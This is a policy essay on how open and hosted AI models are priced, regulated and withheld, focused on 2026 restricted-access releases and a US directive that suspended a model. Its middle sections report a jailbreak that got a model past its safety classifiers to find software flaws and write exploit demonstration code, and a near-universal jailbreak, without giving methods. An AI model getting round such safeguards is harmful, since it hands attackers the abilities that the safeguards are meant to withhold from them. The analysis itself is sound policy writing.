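Most companies that use open-weight models rent them from a host, and hosts run the same model differently. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests and services on AI Ping, a Chinese platform that compares hosts, in the last three months of 2025. The platform listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1, two popular Chinese models.

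Prices were mostly within 5 percent of the original developer's, but the services varied in other ways. Some hosts accepted much shorter texts than others for the same model, so a long claims file might fit at one host but not at another. Some responded slowly to fewer than 0.3 percent of requests, others to nearly 5 percent. Several reported errors badly. A host might send a "success" code with an empty reply, and an insurer whose software relied on that code would think the letter had been processed.

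Choosing a host well saved money or time. For about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, the developer's own service would have charged 7,355 yuan, while AI Ping's automatic choice of host cut the cost to 4,577. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the same approach produced text about 90 percent faster. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which sells this kind of routing, and they did not check whether the cheaper answers were equally good. They also couldn't confirm that each host was running the published weights, and Gao and colleagues had already found hosts whose answers didn't match.

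An insurer can run the same comparison before it chooses a host, and it can leave a bad one without changing models.

### Costs, licences and copies that stay in circulation

According to KIberblick, the smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors or four of the newer GB300s. If the insurer rented eight processors at, say, $5 an hour each, it would pay $960 a day, even if no letters arrived. Amazon's Bedrock service charges $1 per million input tokens for the same model, so reading 500 letters a day, at 2,000 tokens each including instructions, would cost $1. It would make sense for a company to run Ergo itself only if it had far more work or if its data could not leave the building.

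An insurer in Lyon might have such data. Bedrock offers Ergo in its European regions only with global routing, which can send requests to data centres anywhere. For sorting letters, the insurer would do better with a small open-weight model on one processor in its own office. The insurer would still need someone to maintain the machine and retest the model after changes, and that salary would soon exceed any savings on tokens.

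The insurer also depends on whoever trains the next base model, even though it holds the weights of its current one. In AI Ping's data, five model families received 87.4 percent of the requests that Li and colleagues counted. The insurer can keep using an old model forever, but it can't pretrain a better one, and a developer may decide not to publish its next model. The insurer can't reproduce its current model either. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

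The developer cannot take back a model it has released. Ergo's licence forbids users to remove its safeguards, but within a day of the release KIberblick found altered versions without them on Hugging Face. Amazon's only options were to ask Hugging Face to delete those versions and to sue the people it could identify.

### When EU law treats the modifier as the provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and a company that modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold.

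The insurer is nowhere near the line. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the active weights × the tokens. For Inkling, which read 45 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

Three passes through 3,000 letters of 200 tokens each total 1.8 million tokens and require about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The insurer would need more than eight million times as much training to reach a third of Inkling's total.

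By contrast, if three quarters of the computing behind Composer 2 was Cursor's own, Cursor used about three times as much to change the model as Moonshot used to make it. By the Commission's test, Cursor would then be the provider of Composer 2 in Europe. It would have to document its changes, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the data it added, while Moonshot would remain responsible for the original model. The duties are heavier if the base model counts as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission expected few companies to meet its test for becoming a provider at first, and it left itself room to change the threshold.

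A separate part of the Act regulates systems by their purpose, regardless of the amount of training. An insurer that builds a system to set premiums for health or life insurance becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it hasn't changed any weights. Sorting letters about leaking roofs isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for uses on that list until December 2027, but not the duties of model providers. Amazon's terms describe Ergo as neither designed nor tested for high-risk uses, so an insurer that used it to set health premiums would have to prove the system's safety without Amazon's help.

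## 2026: the most capable models by approval only

After OpenAI dropped its API's waiting list in 2021, a customer with a credit card could usually use the best language model a company sold. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to organisations it had chosen, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By July, the White House was also choosing customers, according to press reports.

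### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Anthropic attributes this skill to the model's general ability with complex software. Someone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first. It initially withheld the whole model from everyone else, whatever they wanted to use it for.

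The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover the partners' use.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations for which a compromise of their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI had judged applicants in 2020 mainly by what they planned to build, but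 a harmless use, such as sorting an insurer's letters, would not have been enough to get an organisation into Glasswing.

The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, which suggests the head start was useful. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools, but only about 200 had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the organisations it left out had little time to prepare.

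Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for alarming the government. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology and science advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks granted that there was some truth in it, according to an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

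### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for vetting the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

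The order rules out using its section on frontier models to require a licence or any other approval before release. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that the government and a developer don't choose as a trusted partner can't use the order to challenge their decision.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with different safeguards

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic judged its safeguards ready and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model like this. Anthropic still held that view on 2 June, when it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

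Anthropic confirms in its launch announcement that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it released the same day to Glasswing partners, are the same underlying model. They differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists.

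| Version | Safeguards removed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | Any customer |
| Mythos 5 for security work | Cybersecurity | Glasswing partners |
| Version for biomedical research | Biology and chemistry | A small number of approved researchers, from a later date |

Anthropic made the biology filter especially broad, so that it caught most requests about biology or chemistry. In one test, the company's models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. That skill is useful for designing gene therapies, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

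Because only the filters differ, the provider keeps the savings of serving everyone the same weights. A hospital laboratory and a bank's security team can get quite different behaviour from those weights, but only the provider can change the filters. However the insurer writes its prompt, Opus 4.8 will answer if a classifier flags the letter.

If the chemistry filter catches 20 of the insurer's 500 daily letters because they describe chlorine burns, leaking fuel oil or poisoned livestock, a second model would answer those letters, and the two models might disagree about what counts as urgent. The insurer should record which model answered each letter and check each model's accuracy separately. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered any filter, but that is an average over all its customers, and an insurer that covers farms and chemical plants could trigger them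 much more often.

Another filter checks for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic was worried about large-scale copying, so the filter would probably not flag an insurer that had Fable 5 label a few thousand letters to train its own small model. It might flag a firm that did this with millions of documents.

Anthropic also began keeping all requests to these models, and the models' answers, for 30 days, including those that came through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train on this data and to log every time a person looked at it. Monitoring many requests together can reveal attacks that can't be detected from any single request.

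### The directive of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop letting foreign nationals use it or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

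The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. The information came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

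Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If so, the government had stopped people from using Fable 5 for something they could do just as well with a cheaper model.

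Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but many outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by Sunday evening, two days after the directive, including the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode. They argued that the restrictions would hurt defenders more than attackers. According to SC Media, they called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said the jailbreak allowed the model only to review code for security problems. Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

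The experts' claim also weakens Anthropic's original reason for Glasswing. If these models aren't uniquely good at hacking, restricting them to 200 organisations protected the public less than Anthropic suggested.

The directive is easier to defend as a response to what the jailbreak might lead to, though that concern justifies testing the filters and doesn't explain why an American could be trusted with the jailbreak and a Canadian couldn't. Only Fable 5's filters kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, and someone had got past them within days. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the UK AI Security Institute, after only brief testing, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. An official could reasonably have wanted two weeks to find out how serious the problem was.

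### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna, but offered all three only to a small group of partners. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this limit after seeing the company's plans. According to the Associated Press, roughly 20 customers had approval, and OpenAI named none of them.

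OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer, which would give the government much more control. In both accounts, the decision to limit the release was not entirely OpenAI's. The restriction covered even Luna, the cheapest version, which an insurer might have used for its letters.

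OpenAI agreed to the request but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step towards a broad release within weeks, and it released GPT-5.6 to ordinary customers in July. OpenAI had a commercial interest in objecting to the process, but Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected more strongly. She said the administration was deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

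Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, was still unavailable to everyone. An official worried about the safeguards failing could defend restoring Mythos 5 first, since the government knew who the Mythos users were.

### What Anthropic did to get Fable 5 back

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A software company that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June therefore got a different product under the same name on 1 July, although the weights may not have changed. Choosing a dated version doesn't protect a customer from this if the provider changes the filters separately.

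Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what people can do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
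- How little work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

The first question resembles the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed for open models. Amazon's technique would score very low on it if Anthropic's comparison is right. A scale like this would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June. But the companies drafting it also sell the models, so somebody else should decide how high a score justifies taking a model off the market.

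Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the settlement "good news" but said the episode showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox. Anthropic had said throughout that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law set out a clear and fair process.

### The White House and the trusted partners

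On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One source said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for each partner, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, in doubt. A source also said that the White House would make these decisions through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse it had launched that week. The executive order had asked for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and gave it no role in choosing customers.

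A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that testing and meetings were voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The next day, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) presented the change as established, but it relied on CNBC's report and is not independent confirmation.

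The denial is hard to reconcile with what officials had said in June. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The arrangement may well have been formally voluntary, but OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the government forcing a competitor's best model off the market, and few companies would have felt free to refuse.

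Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. They would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Two days after that article, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported a planned exemption for lower-cost open models. Since nobody can recall an open model after its release, one could equally argue for examining a dangerous one beforehand.

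In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favoured the large companies, which had read the rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Small developers can't prepare for tests they haven't seen. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to join the "trusted partner" programme, which gives early access to new models, and that people outside the administration were confused about who its members were.

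By 13 October the government still hadn't published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and listed basic unanswered questions, including which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Anthropic has since made access to its strongest models somewhat more orderly. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations, again as one model with different safeguards. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes separate application programmes for security work and the life sciences, and a further route through Anthropic's security product for large businesses. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An insurer that wants Mythos 5.2 for general office work can't apply, but it can use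 the same weights through Fable 5.2, and the different safeguards would probably have no noticeable effect on a task like sorting letters.

### How hosted control performed

Advocates of hosting had argued that a provider could withdraw a dangerous model, and Anthropic showed that it could. It received the government's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had taken both models offline by the end of the evening.

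The withdrawal was fast but very imprecise. Anthropic's filters work roughly like Shevlane's keycard, but the company couldn't sort customers by nationality, so it locked everybody out for 19 days to comply with a rule about foreigners. Providers could solve this by checking passports, but they would then collect far more information about people who only want a letter sorted.

Shevlane had also responded to worries about the power of AI companies by suggesting that governments could make the rules. In June the US government took some decisions away from the companies, but mostly without publishing rules for making them. The European Commission's emergency powers, by contrast, are set out in a public regulation. Anthropic had a strong product, a large technical staff and access to senior officials, and it got the American decision reversed through two weeks of negotiation. A firm left off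 the list of 20 customers had no comparable way to object, and might not have known whether the government or OpenAI had excluded it.

The government has good reason to keep the details of its hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. It has much less reason to hide which kinds of organisation qualify as trusted partners, how long a decision takes or where to complain.

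### Customers outside the United States

Foreign customers lost the most. Everyone lost Fable 5 for the same 19 days, but when Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, it went only to American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, both foreign and domestic. Just before the directive, the British telecommunications company BT had become the first UK firm to join Glasswing publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). A few Indian organisations had also recently gained access (Free Press Journal, *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). These organisations could presumably keep using the older Mythos Preview, because the directive covered only the two new models.

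American firms with foreign staff are affected too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written by lawyers for AI developers and their customers, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of people who use AI. If Anthropic had been able to apply the June directive precisely, an insurer in Ohio could have continued using Fable 5 but would have had to prevent a Canadian claims clerk from using it.

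The insurer in Lyon can't lobby the Commerce Department, and a contract with Anthropic wouldn't oblige the US government to give notice. The insurer should therefore keep a second model ready, preferably an open-weight one on a machine in France, and test it on the sorted letters every few months. The second model only has to be good enough to get the urgent letters to a clerk until Fable 5 is available again.
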